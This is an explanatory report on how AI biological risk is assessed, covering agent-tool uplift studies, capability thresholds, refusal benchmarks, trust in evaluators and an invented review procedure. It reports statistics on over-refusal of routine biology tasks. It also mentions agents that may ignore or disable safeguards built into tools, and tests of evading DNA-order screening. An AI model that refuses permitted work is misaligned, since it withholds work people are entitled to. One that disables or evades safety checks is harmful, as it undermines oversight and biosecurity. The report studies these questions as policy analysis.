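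Lee and colleagues tested agents built on seven leading language models. They first asked the agents which biological tool would suit a particular job, and many scored around 80 per cent, even when choosing from 53 tools. On questions that described a biological goal, most scores were between 30 and 70 per cent. Refusals explain part of the drop, but models that almost never refused also did worse on these questions.

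The agents then tried to operate two tools, one that predicts which mutations might help a virus escape antibodies and one that designs proteins. The agents could often run the tools and produce sensible output, but most were not fully reliable. A single mistake in handling the data, which a user watching the agent might have corrected, spoiled many otherwise reasonable attempts. More detailed instructions didn't always help, and the agents did worse with them on one task involving an influenza protein.

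Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 refused the tasks involving viral proteins or ran into content filters, so the results don't show what the models could have done without safeguards. On a task involving a harmless fluorescent protein, the best open-weight models were about as reliable as the closed ones. That task tested only basic operation, so it may have been too easy to reveal a difference.

Lee and colleagues installed the tools beforehand, made none of the proteins in a laboratory and had no people attempt the same tasks for comparison. So their results show that agents can often carry out the first steps of using a biological tool, but not that a novice with an agent could design anything that works.

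Even so, the results are a problem for anyone who assesses agents and tools separately. Suppose one team finds that a design tool is powerful but that only a few thousand specialists can use it, and another finds that a language model can't design proteins by itself. Each team might reasonably rate its own system as low risk. But an agent built on the language model may be able to run the design tool for people who couldn't use it themselves, and neither team has tested for that.

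In its July 2026 brief, the Frontier Model Forum also suggests that an agent might use published papers to reproduce some of what a restricted tool does, or help to restore an ability that a developer had removed by filtering the training data. Assessors who rated a tool as less risky because of these measures would then understate the risk. The Forum warns that safeguards inside a tool are unlikely to be enough, because agents may ignore or disable them.

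The brief calls its concerns preliminary, and many of them are experts' expectations. It cites Lee and colleagues for its statement that agents can already select and operate biological tools, so the statement is not independent confirmation of their results.

The Frontier Model Forum recommends testing agents and tools together, but the number of combinations grows quickly. Seven agents and 57 tools make 399 pairs, of which Lee and colleagues tested 14. If each agent could use any two tools together, there would be more than 11,000 combinations. An assessor could start with the 13 Red tools, which would make 91 pairs with the same seven agents. Each new agent would add 13 more pairs, so an unchanged tool may need a new assessment when someone releases a better agent.

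## What should happen when tests cannot rule out danger?

Nobody can test every combination of agent and tool before a release, so developers have to decide with incomplete evidence. Their tests can show that a dangerous ability is present, show that it is absent, or do neither.

Suppose a government considers AI dangerous if it at least doubles a novice's chance of completing certain laboratory tasks. A trial would establish the danger if its 95 per cent confidence interval lay entirely above 2, and would rule it out if the interval lay entirely below 2. The Active Site trial's pooled estimate was a 1.4-fold increase, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62, so the trial did neither. If the limit had been a threefold increase, the same trial would have ruled out the danger, at least for those tasks and the models of mid-2025.

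When a test is inconclusive, the outcome depends on who has the burden of proof. The test leads to restrictions if developers have to show that a model is safe, but to an ordinary release if critics or regulators have to show that it is dangerous. The burden of proof is also likely to affect the quality of the tests. A company that has to prove safety has a reason to pay for a large trial, whereas one that can release a model until someone proves it dangerous may be better off with a small trial that finds nothing.

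### From exception to default

A capability threshold is the level of ability at which a developer has said it will add safeguards or restrict a model. Under the version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* that applied in May 2025, the company could release a model if its abilities were "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds, or if stronger safeguards were in place. Anthropic therefore had the burden of showing that a model met one of these conditions.

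This first made a difference with Claude Opus 4. The threshold was the ability to significantly help people with a basic scientific education to obtain, produce or deploy chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), Opus 4 did clearly better than an earlier model on stand-in tasks, and some outside testers found it qualitatively different from anything they had tested. Anthropic had not established that Opus 4 crossed the threshold, but could not rule it out. The company added filters that check questions and answers in real time, at first only for biological weapons, and tightened security against theft of the model's weights.

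Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 Protections* says the company acted early partly so that it could develop and refine the safeguards before it needed them. Anthropic said it might remove them if Opus 4 turned out to be below the threshold.

Claude Sonnet 4, a less capable model from the same generation, did not come close to the threshold. The effect of treating the two models differently was still visible in 2026. *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) reported how 52 models responded to SecureBio's set of hazardous and benign prompts. Opus 4 refused just over 90 per cent of the hazardous ones, and Sonnet 4 refused 28 per cent.

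OpenAI made a similar decision in July 2025, when it classified ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web and carry out tasks for a user, as "High" in biology and chemistry. Earlier that year it had rated its deep research system a medium risk because it judged that the system could help experts plan how to reproduce a known biological threat. OpenAI said it had no definitive evidence that ChatGPT agent could help a novice cause severe biological harm, and described the High classification as a precaution. It has kept that classification for later models, including GPT-5.5.

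Google DeepMind sets an "alert threshold" below its critical threshold. Marshall and colleagues report that Gemini 3 Pro reached the alert threshold but not the critical one, and that Google DeepMind added precautionary safeguards. An alert threshold is useful because it lets the company act on uncertainty without pretending that the model is clearly safe or clearly dangerous.

By June 2026, precaution had become routine. In its system card for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic said it would assume the model could help people who had basic training unless it found compelling evidence otherwise.

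### CB-1 and CB-2

Anthropic now has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons:

- *CB-1* concerns known weapons. A model crosses it if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background to make or obtain, and then use, a weapon that could cause catastrophic damage.
- *CB-2* concerns new weapons. A model crosses it if it can replace the scarce experts whose absence is the main barrier to developing them. With such a model, a well-resourced team could go all the way from design to use without recruiting one of the world's few leading specialists.

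Anthropic released Mythos 5 to the public under the name Claude Fable 5, with extra safeguards, and planned to give vetted users access to more of its biological abilities. It treated the model as CB-1 even though the results of automated tests were mixed. On two long virology tasks, Mythos 5 beat the score that Anthropic considers notable on one and just missed it on the other. On a test of evading the safety checks on DNA orders, it fell short of the lower of two levels of concern. These results could not have changed the classification by themselves, because Anthropic was looking for proof that the ability was absent.

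The CB-2 decision was much harder. Anthropic's strongest evidence that the model had crossed this threshold came from an exercise in protecting rice from a hypothetical engineered fungus. Six biologists with doctorates, three specialists in plant disease and three generalists, each worked with an expert in using language models. After 16 hours, two of the three generalist teams had better plans than any specialist team. Graders estimated that the plans would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI.

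Anthropic took this to suggest that Mythos 5 had cancelled out the specialists' advantage. Six teams are too few to show that. If the two kinds of team were equally good, the generalists would take the top two places one time in five by chance, so this could easily happen even if the specialists were slightly better. All six teams also used the model, so the exercise didn't measure how much the two kinds of team would have differed without it.

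Specialists who tested the model for dangerous abilities called it the strongest they had evaluated. Several said it did work they would otherwise have asked a consultant to do. But they also found that it seldom produced a truly new approach and sometimes carried out plans even after noticing flaws in them. In a separate trial, five teams of three used the model to plan catastrophic scenarios, and every plan had critical gaps. Anthropic had not tested any of the model's biological designs in a laboratory, so it could not tell whether they would work.

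Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 had not crossed the CB-2 threshold, but called this "a much less clear and obvious judgment than with previous models". It also said that the model could probably speed up well-resourced expert teams developing new biological weapons and materially increase their chances of success.

These statements are compatible only because the CB-2 threshold is about replacing experts, not helping them. A model could make a team that already has a world-class virologist much more dangerous, by raising the chance that its attempt succeeds, without replacing anyone. A model can therefore add a lot of risk while remaining below the threshold.

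Anthropic had also revised the definition of the threshold on 26 May 2026, about two weeks before it published the Mythos 5 system card, according to its log of policy updates. The earlier wording concerned assistance to moderately resourced teams with expert backing, according to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*. Anthropic describes the change as a clarification, but assisting a team is easier than replacing its most important member, so Mythos 5 might well have crossed the threshold as previously worded. Anthropic says the new wording better matches the threat it is worried about, which may be true, but it could have removed the doubt by judging the model under both versions.

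The burden of proof also seems to have moved. In 2025 a model had to be well below a threshold to avoid the next level of safeguards, but in 2026 Anthropic placed Mythos 5 near the CB-2 threshold and still treated the threshold as uncrossed. The company added filters that stop ordinary users from getting help with advanced biological research, but kept its existing level of security. It acknowledged that a determined state could have a significant chance of getting the model's biological abilities without the safeguards, for instance by stealing the weights. The new precautions therefore do more to stop ordinary users than to stop the best-resourced groups, which are CB-2's focus.

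Anthropic reached the same conclusion about Claude Mythos 5.1 in September 2026, "with some uncertainty", and kept the same biological safeguards. *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* urges the company to work with outsiders on new CB-2 tests, run larger trials with people and commission independent risk assessments. The reviewers knew of no automated CB-2 test introduced since May. Better tests would help most here because the model is so close to the threshold that a modest error could change the answer.

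### A simple decision rule

One way to decide what to do about an uncertain danger is to restrict a model when:

*p* × *L* > *C*

Here *p* is the probability that the model is dangerous, *L* is the loss that restricting it would prevent if it is dangerous, and *C* is the loss that the restriction would cause, including any useful research it prevents or delays.

Suppose that tests leave a 2 per cent chance that a new model would seriously help attackers, and that filters would cost society 500 million dollars a year. The decision then depends on the estimated loss (all these numbers are invented):

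| Loss avoided per year if the model is dangerous | Multiplied by 2 per cent | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 5 billion dollars | 100 million dollars | Don't restrict |
| 25 billion dollars | 500 million dollars | Break-even |
| 100 billion dollars | 2 billion dollars | Restrict |

The test results are the same in every row, so two assessors could agree completely about what a model can do and still reach opposite decisions because they disagree about how much harm would follow. Real estimates of harm are uncertain enough for this to happen. Righetti valued the extra deaths in his first AI scenario at about $100 billion a year, but the low end of his range for deaths was less than a tenth of the central figure. A difference that large would reverse the decision in this example.

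The rule can also be used to estimate the value of better evidence. In the bottom row, the developer restricts the model and society pays 500 million dollars. With a perfect test, society would pay only in the 2 per cent of cases where the danger was real, or 10 million dollars on average, so the test would be worth up to 490 million dollars in the first year. Even in the top row, where the developer releases the model without restrictions, the test would be worth up to 90 million dollars.

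The rule is easy to abuse, because anyone who imagines a large enough loss can use it to justify almost any restriction. An assessor should have to explain where the figure for *L* comes from and how much of that loss the restriction would prevent. If half of all attackers would switch to another model, for instance, *L* should be half as large.

### The case against acting on thin evidence

*The Shift in Rhetoric on AI and Biothreats Is a Lesson* (2024), from the American think tank the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), argues against early regulation. ITIF observed that experts had warned of AI making bioterrorism easy and that some had called for a ban on open-source language models. Studies then found little or no uplift, it noted. It argued that a ban would have held back innovation without addressing the main biosecurity problems, and it preferred strengthening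 biosafety rules that apply whatever technology people use.

Peppin and colleagues make a more scientific argument in *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, putting the burden of proof on those who claim there is a danger. They quote the maxim that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence. They found that researchers had mostly tested access to information, which is only an early step towards an attack, and that one contractor had been involved in most of the studies. They wanted governments to pay for better threat models and experiments before requiring companies to run tests of doubtful value.

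Some factual claims in both works are out of date. ITIF relied on studies of GPT-4 and similar models, and the uplift studies in Peppin and colleagues' 2025 review tested nothing newer than GPT-4 and Claude 3. None of the reviewed studies that compared AI with the internet alone found a clearly significant gain, but two trials in 2026 found large gains on written or computer-based tasks. Peppin and colleagues also knew of no public experiments on AI writing code for automated laboratories, but Liu and colleagues have since had AI do this successfully. Peppin and colleagues expected most people to find specialised biological tools too difficult to use, although AI agents can now carry out some of the first steps.

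Other parts of their argument have held up better. No trial has yet found a significant overall gain in a wet lab, and most tests still cover only some of the steps needed for an attack.

ITIF also treated a failure to find danger as proof that there was none, a mistake that is still common. It quoted RAND as concluding that language models "do not increase the risk" of a biological attack, but RAND's trial had found only that the difference between its groups was not statistically significant.

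The opposite mistake is to treat "could not rule it out" as a finding of danger. Developers could say this about almost any capable model, so a precaution can become permanent unless they also say what evidence would let them lift it. Anthropic said it might remove its safeguards for Opus 4, and a year later they were the default for its most capable models.

### Waiting for proof

People who want proof before any restriction have to say what would count as proof. A large laboratory trial would probably finish too late to cover the newest models, and the only completely convincing evidence might be an attack. Anthropic also found that establishing what a model can do takes longer as the model gets closer to a threshold, so the wait is likely to be longest for the models that matter most.

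In the bottom row of the example, each year of waiting costs an expected 2 billion dollars, four times as much as the filters. The mistakes also differ in how easily they can be reversed. A company can switch off an unnecessary filter on its own servers, but nobody can undo an epidemic or recall a model's weights after their release.

This is a good argument for narrow, temporary restrictions while research continues, but a much weaker one for something like the ban on open-source models that ITIF opposed, which would have had far greater downsides and been harder to reverse. Peppin and colleagues say it would be irresponsible to dismiss the possibility that AI adds to biological risk, so their disagreement with the companies is mainly about how much to restrict before the evidence improves.

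### What restrictions cost researchers

Safeguards already block some routine biology research. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on routine research tasks and on 46 fictional tasks that concealed a hazard. Depending on the model and software, the agents refused 7 to 74 per cent of the routine tasks and 1 to 62 per cent of the hazardous ones. Nearly every combination of model and software refused routine tasks more often than hazardous ones.

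The likely reason is that most refusals came from filters that react to the wording of a request. GPT-5.5's filter blocked 40 per cent of the routine tasks, while the model itself declined only 4 per cent. One routine task asked for molecules that bind to a snake toxin, which could lead to an antivenom, but the word "toxin" could trigger a refusal. A hazardous task asked in neutral language for help producing a protein, and only someone who examined the attached file would discover that it was toxic.

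This comparison makes the safeguards look a little worse than they are. Experts wrote the hazardous tasks without obvious warning words, so a low refusal rate partly reflects how well they hid the danger. Wintermute and colleagues also say that the routine tasks are not perfectly safe, and that the right refusal rate depends on who is using the system and what other protections exist.

The results from BioTIER are more encouraging, since most of the 52 models answered more than 98 per cent of the benign prompts. The main exceptions were Anthropic's models with the strictest safeguards. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused 96.4 per cent of the hazardous prompts, more than any other model, but answered only 76.3 per cent of the benign ones. Most of the benign prompts it refused were about subjects close to dangerous ones.

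The two benchmarks differ partly because they use different standards for which questions models should answer. Marshall and colleagues think that models should refuse some dual-use research questions from the general public and answer them for verified scientists. Wintermute and colleagues count dual-use work as routine if it resembles published research. Some apparent over-refusal therefore reflects a disagreement about policy, which more accurate filters would not resolve.

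Agents also have more chances to be interrupted than chatbots. If a filter wrongly blocks 2 per cent of steps, and the errors are independent, it will stop about a third of 20-step tasks. A filter that seems accurate when tested on single questions could still be a serious nuisance in a long analysis.

An assessor would need to know the value of the lost work to estimate *C*, but neither benchmark measures it. A scientist whose question is refused may rephrase it, use another model or apply for special access. When Fable 5's filters block a question in Anthropic's own apps, a less capable Claude model answers instead, so the user loses much less than they would with no answer. Still, Mowshowitz, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, calls the range of affected biology questions "sometimes comically" broad. Anthropic says it put coverage ahead of precision to launch the model sooner.

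### Why a refusal rate does not measure risk

A model that refuses 95 per cent of hazardous prompts is not necessarily safer than one that refuses 10 per cent, because refusal rates don't measure how much the models' answers would help. BioTIER records only whether a model provides the kind of information requested, and counts a wrong or incomplete answer the same as an excellent one. GPT-3.5 Turbo refused fewer than 30 per cent of BioTIER's hazardous prompts, but it is an old, weak model whose answers may be of little use.

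An average refusal rate can also hide an important gap. One subject, which Marshall and colleagues leave unnamed for safety reasons, made up more than 40 per cent of the hazardous prompts that each of the four strictest models answered. If that subject covers a step that holds attackers back, an average refusal rate of 95 per cent is not very reassuring.

Attackers can also choose which model to ask. DeepSeek-V3.1 answered 379 of the 398 hazardous prompts by itself, and adding five more models raised the total only to 388. One company's strict policy therefore does little to keep this information from a determined person. It may still deny them better help, since the most capable models tend to have the strongest safeguards. The harm the policy prevents depends on how much more useful the restricted model would be than the best unrestricted alternative, which a refusal rate doesn't measure.

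## What would make a risk assessment procedure trustworthy?

Better measurements would narrow disagreements about AI's biological risks, but someone would still have to decide which harms count and how strong the evidence must be. Most people affected can't check those decisions, so they need some other reason to accept them.

Being trusted is different from deserving trust. A company with a good reputation can be believed even when its test was careless, while a careful government laboratory can get the right answer and convince nobody because people dislike the government. The philosopher Onora O'Neill has argued that the aim should be more trust in those who deserve it, not more trust in general. Surveys can measure whom people trust, but judging whether a procedure deserves trust requires examining its details.

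### Whom the public trusts

Pew Research Center (2026) surveyed 5,119 American adults between 17 and 23 February 2026. Only 5 per cent had a great deal or quite a bit of confidence in the US government "to regulate the use of artificial intelligence (AI) effectively", while 67 per cent had not too much or none, up from 62 per cent in August 2024. Eight per cent had at least quite a bit of confidence in American companies "to develop and use artificial intelligence (AI) responsibly", and 59 per cent had not too much or none, the same as in 2024.

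Politics probably explains some of the change in attitudes to government. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) reports that the parties have switched positions on this question, and the presidency changed hands between the two surveys. An election can therefore change how much people trust government testers even if the testers and their methods stay the same.

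When surveys include independent experts as an option, respondents favour them by a wide margin. In a spring 2025 Gallup survey, described in Vigers and Lall's *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*, 72 per cent of American adults thought independent experts should run safety tests before release, 48 per cent thought the government should, and 37 per cent thought each company should.

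Anthropic (2026) found the same order in a survey of 51,993 Americans, which YouGov ran online from 1 November to 11 December 2025. The survey asked whom people trusted to make decisions about how AI is developed and used, which is a broader question than who should test it. Forty-three per cent trusted independent experts, 20 per cent the federal government and 15 per cent AI companies. The result suits Anthropic's policy, since it wants mandatory independent testing, but it also reflects poorly on AI companies, including Anthropic.

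In June 2026, Anthropic and the US government were arguing over the safety of a new model, according to Verasight's *What do Americans from both parties agree on?* (2026). Verasight's *June 2026 AI Survey* (2026) asked 1,690 adults on 18 and 19 June "who do you trust more to determine whether the model is safe?" The government got 30 per cent and Anthropic 14 per cent, and the other 56 per cent said they didn't know enough to have an opinion. In the same survey, 89 per cent supported independent review of the most powerful systems before deployment, though that figure may be inflated because the question had no "undecided" option.

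British opinion looks similar. According to CIR Magazine's *Public support independent AI regulation*, polling for the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of technology, found that 89 per cent supported an independent AI regulator with enforcement powers and 84 per cent feared the government would put its partnerships with large technology companies first.

None of these surveys included a question about who should assess biological risk or what would make an expert independent. Someone who prefers "independent experts" might change their mind if they learned that a developer had chosen and paid those experts.

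### Nine properties and what they prevent

A procedure that deserved trust would need at least these properties:

| Property | Failure it prevents |
|---|---|
| Assessors fix the methods and thresholds before testing | Someone moves the threshold after seeing the score |
| The developer can't choose, pay or silence the evaluator | The evaluator softens a finding to keep a client |
| The evaluators have enough expertise | They miss a dangerous answer, or take alarm at a harmless one |
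| A second team can reproduce the results | One team's mistake decides the outcome |
| The report states its uncertainty | Readers take "no significant effect" to mean "no effect" |
| The report records dissent | A divided panel looks unanimous |
| Others can challenge the findings | An error stands because nobody was able to contest it |
| Assessors set a date for reassessment | People rely on a result after the system has changed |
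| Assessors later check whether they were right | They repeat the same errors for years |

*AI and biosecurity* (Bloomfield, Pannu and colleagues, 2024), an article mainly by researchers at Johns Hopkins and Stanford, similarly calls for officials to set thresholds in advance and make it clear when a model has crossed one. If assessors later have good reason to revise a threshold, they can publish the result under both versions, as Anthropic could have done for its CB-2 threshold.

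Recording dissent matters most when a few people are much more worried than the rest. If seven panel members put the chance of serious danger at 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 20 and 30 per cent, the median is 2 per cent. A report that gave only the median would hide that two members put the chance at ten or more times that figure.

A right to challenge findings can easily become one-sided. A developer has a strong reason to contest an alarming result and can afford the lawyers and statisticians to do it, but nobody has an equally strong reason to contest a reassuring one. The procedure would therefore have to give that job to someone, such as a public health agency or a panel member appointed to look for missed dangers.

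It is hard to check a risk assessment against later events because the outcome that matters most is so rare. But assessors also make assumptions about who will misuse a model and whether its safeguards will hold, and they can check these against what happens. *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) reports that between December 2025 and August 2026 Anthropic found five possible attempts to use its models in ways that could support biological weapons, and disrupted them. In two, researchers wanted help with experiments to enhance dangerous viruses. Anthropic concluded that state actors routinely get round its access controls. An assessor who had worried only about lone amateurs should revise that assumption, although a company can report only the cases it detects.

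### The gain-of-function assessment

Biologists have already argued publicly about research that might either prevent a pandemic or start one. Gain-of-function research gives an organism a new or stronger ability. The disputed experiments make viruses more harmful or more transmissible, partly to learn which natural mutations to watch for. In 2011 the public learned that two teams had made bird flu spread through the air between ferrets. In 2014 American government laboratories had several accidents with dangerous pathogens.

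In October 2014 the White House paused new federal funding for such experiments on influenza, SARS and MERS while it reconsidered its policy. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, commissioned the consultancy Gryphon Scientific to assess the risks and benefits. A federal advisory board of outside experts drew up a framework for the assessment beforehand and later reviewed the results. The National Academies also held two public meetings, one near the beginning and one after Gryphon had produced a draft. Outside scientists could therefore influence the assessment before it was finished, whereas the National Research Council's 2008 critique of the bioterrorism assessment came after the government had completed the first version.

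Gryphon calculated the risk of accidents, used a mixture of numbers and judgement to assess the risk of deliberate misuse, and described the benefits in words. For accidents, it mainly compared altered viruses with natural ones. It had too little data on how often laboratory workers make mistakes to give a reliable absolute risk.

Critics objected that NIH, which funded this kind of research, had also commissioned the assessment of it. Scientists also disagreed about the size of the risk. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist at Harvard, and Tom Inglesby, of Johns Hopkins, had estimated in 2014 that each year of such work in one laboratory carried a 0.01 to 0.1 per cent chance of starting a pandemic. Ron Fouchier, who had led one of the ferret studies, thought the risk was many orders of magnitude lower, because their estimate ignored his laboratory's precautions. Even if they had agreed on a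 figure, officials would have had to weigh it against benefits that nobody had quantified.

The advisory board concluded in May 2016 that only a small subset of these experiments needed extra oversight. The White House issued guidance in January 2017, and in December the health department adopted a system for reviewing the riskiest proposals before funding them. NIH then lifted the pause.

The government developed its policy for overseeing research on enhanced pathogens largely in public, but mostly applied it in private. Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Response to AISI’s RFI on Safety Considerations* (2024) notes that this oversight drew criticism because the public could not see who the reviewers were or how they assessed the risks. An AI procedure could fail in the same way if a government consulted widely on its rules but then announced each decision without explanation.

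The process also took 38 months. A review that long, started when GPT-4 came out in March 2023, would have ended in May 2026, several generations of models later. Governments could take years to write the general rules for AI, but would have to apply them to each model in weeks or months.

### What false alarms did to BioWatch

BioWatch is an American programme that samples the air in major cities to detect biological attacks early. According to the Federation of American Scientists, it has struggled with false positives, often because it picked up naturally occurring microbes. These false alarms undermined trust in the system and made it harder to respond quickly.

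A detector of this kind can work properly and still mislead. If it tests for a stretch of DNA that a dangerous bacterium shares with a harmless relative in the soil, it may correctly detect the DNA when there has been no attack. That result is a false alarm only if the question was whether an attack had occurred, rather than whether the DNA was present.

Attacks are so rare that even a very accurate system will produce mostly false alarms. If 600 samplers each give one result a day, they will produce 219,000 results a year. If one result in 10,000 is a false positive, officials will get about 22 false alarms a year. If a real attack happens once every 50 years, there will be about 1,100 false alarms for each real one. After hundreds of false alarms, officials will understandably hesitate to close a city's underground.

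A high score on a biology benchmark, like a BioWatch DNA match, correctly detects something that often has a harmless explanation. Developers now treat their leading models as potentially dangerous by default, and people who hear that warning with every release may stop paying attention. Assessors could protect their credibility by estimating the number of false alarms in advance and publishing what they learn from investigating each one. If they instead raised the threshold to avoid embarrassing false alarms, they would miss more real dangers.

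### Volunteers, Ebola and AI

Bloomfield and colleagues point out that society doesn't rely on scientists' voluntary promises to protect people in experiments or to contain live Ebola virus safely. They think voluntary assessment of biological AI models is inadequate too, because academics are under pressure to publish quickly, many developers know little about biosecurity, and there is no standard way to assess the risk. They would give a US federal agency the power to require independent evaluation of a narrow class of advanced biological models before release, and to impose restrictions if necessary. The reviews would be quick and well funded, and would favour openness by default.

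The comparison works best as an argument against letting developers decide alone. A scientist with a promising drug can't decide for herself that a trial is safe enough for volunteers. American drug regulators also require ethical standards in the trials that companies use to win approval, whoever pays for them, so there is a precedent for rules that cover more than publicly funded research. According to Bettelheim and Owens, researchers from several universities made the same point in 2026, saying that developers of biological models often skip basic safety assessments and that other life scientists would not get away with this.

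In other ways, AI is a poor fit. Volunteers in a drug trial can learn about the risks and refuse to take part, but the public can't opt out of a pandemic. An ethics board reviews a written plan and can require researchers to come back if they want to change it. Nobody can enforce that for a model whose weights are public. For example, when Evo was trained on genomes, its developers left out viruses that infect organisms with complex cells, including people. Within weeks of its release, other scientists had trained it on viruses that infect humans. Those viruses were from a harmless family, but Evo's developers could not have prevented the change.

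Guarding a closed AI model is like guarding Ebola virus. The virus stays in a secure laboratory and the model's weights stay on guarded servers, so in both cases an inspector can check the locks and the list of people with access. But past outbreaks have shown that Ebola is dangerous, while assessors must first find out whether an AI model is.

The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security also suggests reviewing some biological models before anyone builds them. The funder and a board of biosecurity and AI experts would examine the developer's plans, much as reviewers examine proposals for risky virus research. This could prevent a dangerous model from being built. However, the board would have to rely on the abilities that developers reasonably expect a model to have, and a model's actual abilities often surprise its developers.

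### One report for the public, another for reviewers

Participants at the Federation of American Scientists' roundtable suggested publishing findings for democratic accountability while sharing sensitive details through protected channels. The public would get the conclusion, the methods and the uncertainty, and cleared reviewers would also get the hazardous details.

The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security proposes something similar, and wants some experts outside government to have secure access to the full details. It gives another reason for secrecy besides the risk to public safety: people who know exactly how a test works can design around it.

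An assessor could write a reassuring public report that the secret evidence doesn't support. Outsiders can reduce this risk in several ways without seeing the evidence.

One way is to check that nobody has rewritten the secret test plan. A computer can turn any document into a short string of characters called a hash. Changing even a comma produces a different hash, and it is practically impossible to work backwards from the hash to an unknown document. Someone could still guess a very short plan by trying every possibility, so the assessor should first add a long random number to the plan. The assessor then publishes the hash before testing begins. Afterwards, a cleared reviewer calculates the hash of the plan on file, including the random number. If the two hashes match, the plan is the original, though the match doesn't show that the plan was any good.

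Reviewers can also check the public report claim by claim. Suppose it makes 40 claims based on secret evidence, and four are unsupported. A reviewer who checks ten at random has a 30 per cent chance of missing all four. Checking 20 reduces that to about 5 per cent. The reviewers should choose the claims themselves, and publish how many they checked and how many failed.

An assessor can also divide the test into two parts of similar difficulty, one harmless and public, the other secret. Anyone with access to the model can repeat the public part. If the assessor reported a score of 60 per cent on that part and outsiders keep getting 45, the outsiders have reason to doubt the secret result too. Matching scores are weaker evidence that the secret result is right, because a developer could train its model on the public questions.

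These checks still require people to trust the reviewers, so it matters who chooses them. If the developer picks one, a public health body picks another and the third is chosen by lottery from qualified experts, a false report would need the cooperation of people with different interests. Each reviewer should be free to say publicly, without giving details, that the public report is misleading. METR already has a limited version of this right at Anthropic, where it can object publicly to redactions.

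### One model through the whole procedure

Heron is an invented language model. Its developer wants to release it to the public but keep the weights on its own servers. An independent office, which the government set up and funds through a levy on all large developers, runs the review:

| Time | Step |
|---|---|
| Week 1 | The office appoints an evaluator and a panel of seven, who declare their interests |
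| Week 2 | The panel publishes its threshold and the hash of its secret test plan |
| Weeks 3 to 7 | The evaluator runs a trial with people and tests Heron's filters |
| Week 8 | The panel and the developer receive the results |
| Weeks 9 to 11 | The developer and a public health agency can challenge them |
| Week 12 | Cleared reviewers check the draft public report against the secret evidence |
| Week 13 | The panel votes and publishes its decision |
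| Month 9 | The panel reassesses Heron and checks its earlier predictions |

The threat model is a novice who needs help with laboratory work. In the trial, 400 novices each spend a day on harmless laboratory tasks, half with an unfiltered version of Heron and half with only the internet. The panel has agreed that the developer can release Heron as usual only if the trial rules out a gain of 15 percentage points or more. If the trial shows that the gain is definitely larger than that, the developer must delay the release. If the result is unclear, the developer can release Heron with biological filters, and only vetted scientists can use it without them.

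Before the trial starts, the panel has to decide what role to give the virologist who best understands the tasks, because she helped write the developer's own tests last year. Excluding her would make the panel more independent but less able to spot a mistake. The panel lets her give evidence and answer questions in a recorded session, but not vote. This is a reasonable compromise, though the people who vote understand the subject less well than she does.

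In week 8 the evaluator reports that 84 of the 200 people with Heron succeeded (42 per cent), compared with 60 of the 200 without it (30 per cent). The gain is 12 percentage points, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from about 3 to 21. Since the interval includes 15, the result is unclear.

The developer objects that the markers had seen chat transcripts attached to some of the notebooks, so they knew who had used Heron and may have marked those people generously. The objection is fair, so a second team marks everything again without the transcripts. This team counts 78 successes with Heron and 62 without, a gain of 8 percentage points, with an interval from about −1 to 17.

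The developer now argues for an ordinary release because the gain is no longer statistically significant. The panel refuses because the rule it published in week 2 requires the trial to rule out a gain of 15 points, and the trial still can't. If the panel hadn't fixed a rule in advance, it might have spent weeks arguing about which question to ask when everyone already knew the answer to each one.

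Security also limits what outsiders can check. Heron's filters blocked 94 of 100 hazardous requests. Biologists outside the panel can't judge whether the other six matter without seeing them, but publishing them would show attackers what to ask. Even saying that one of the six concerned an important step would tell attackers that a gap exists. The panel therefore publishes the number and general seriousness of the failures only after the developer has closed the gaps and the evaluator has tested them again. This gives attackers less information, but it also keeps the public from learning about the problem until the developer has fixed it.

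In week 13 the panel votes five to two for release with filters. One dissenter thinks the filters will obstruct useful research to guard against an unproven danger. The other wants to delay the release because the trial tested only novices, and skilled users might gain more. The report includes both opinions.

A larger trial could have given a clearer answer. If the true gain is 8 points, the evaluator would need about 720 people in each group for an 80 per cent chance of ruling out a gain of 15 points. At the same pace, the trial would take 18 weeks instead of five, and the whole review would take half a year. The panel decides to run the larger trial after release, with the filters in place. This works for Heron because the developer can still change the filters or withdraw the model. The release of an open-weight model can't be reversed, so the panel would have to either accept a long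 delay or decide without the larger trial's results.

By month 9 the larger trial has found a gain of 6 points, with an interval from about 1 to 11, which rules out 15. The panel runs a short test to check that new tools haven't made Heron much more helpful, and then lets the developer relax the filters.

The panel also checks its own judgement. In week 13 each member wrote down the chance that the larger trial would fail to rule out a 15-point gain. The chair said 20 per cent, and the member who wanted a delay said 70 per cent. A common way to score such forecasts is to square the difference between the forecast and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. The trial did rule out a 15-point gain, so the chair scores 0.2² = 0.04 and the other member 0.7² = 0.49, where lower is better. The office would need dozens of forecasts like these before it could tell from the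 scores whose judgement was more reliable.

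## What do current laws and agreements require?

No law yet requires a review like Heron's. The European Union and three American states require large AI developers to assess catastrophic risks, including biological ones, but leave most of the assessing to the developers.

The EU's AI Act of 2024 has applied to new general-purpose models since August 2025. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025, describes one way to comply. Signing it is voluntary, but companies that don't sign must still comply with the Act by other means.

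California was the first US state to act. Its governor signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, having vetoed a stricter bill the year before (Goodwin, *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk*, 2025). New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amended version on 27 March 2026 (Wiley, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). Illinois followed with SB 315 on 6 July 2026, becoming the first state to require independent audits (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026).

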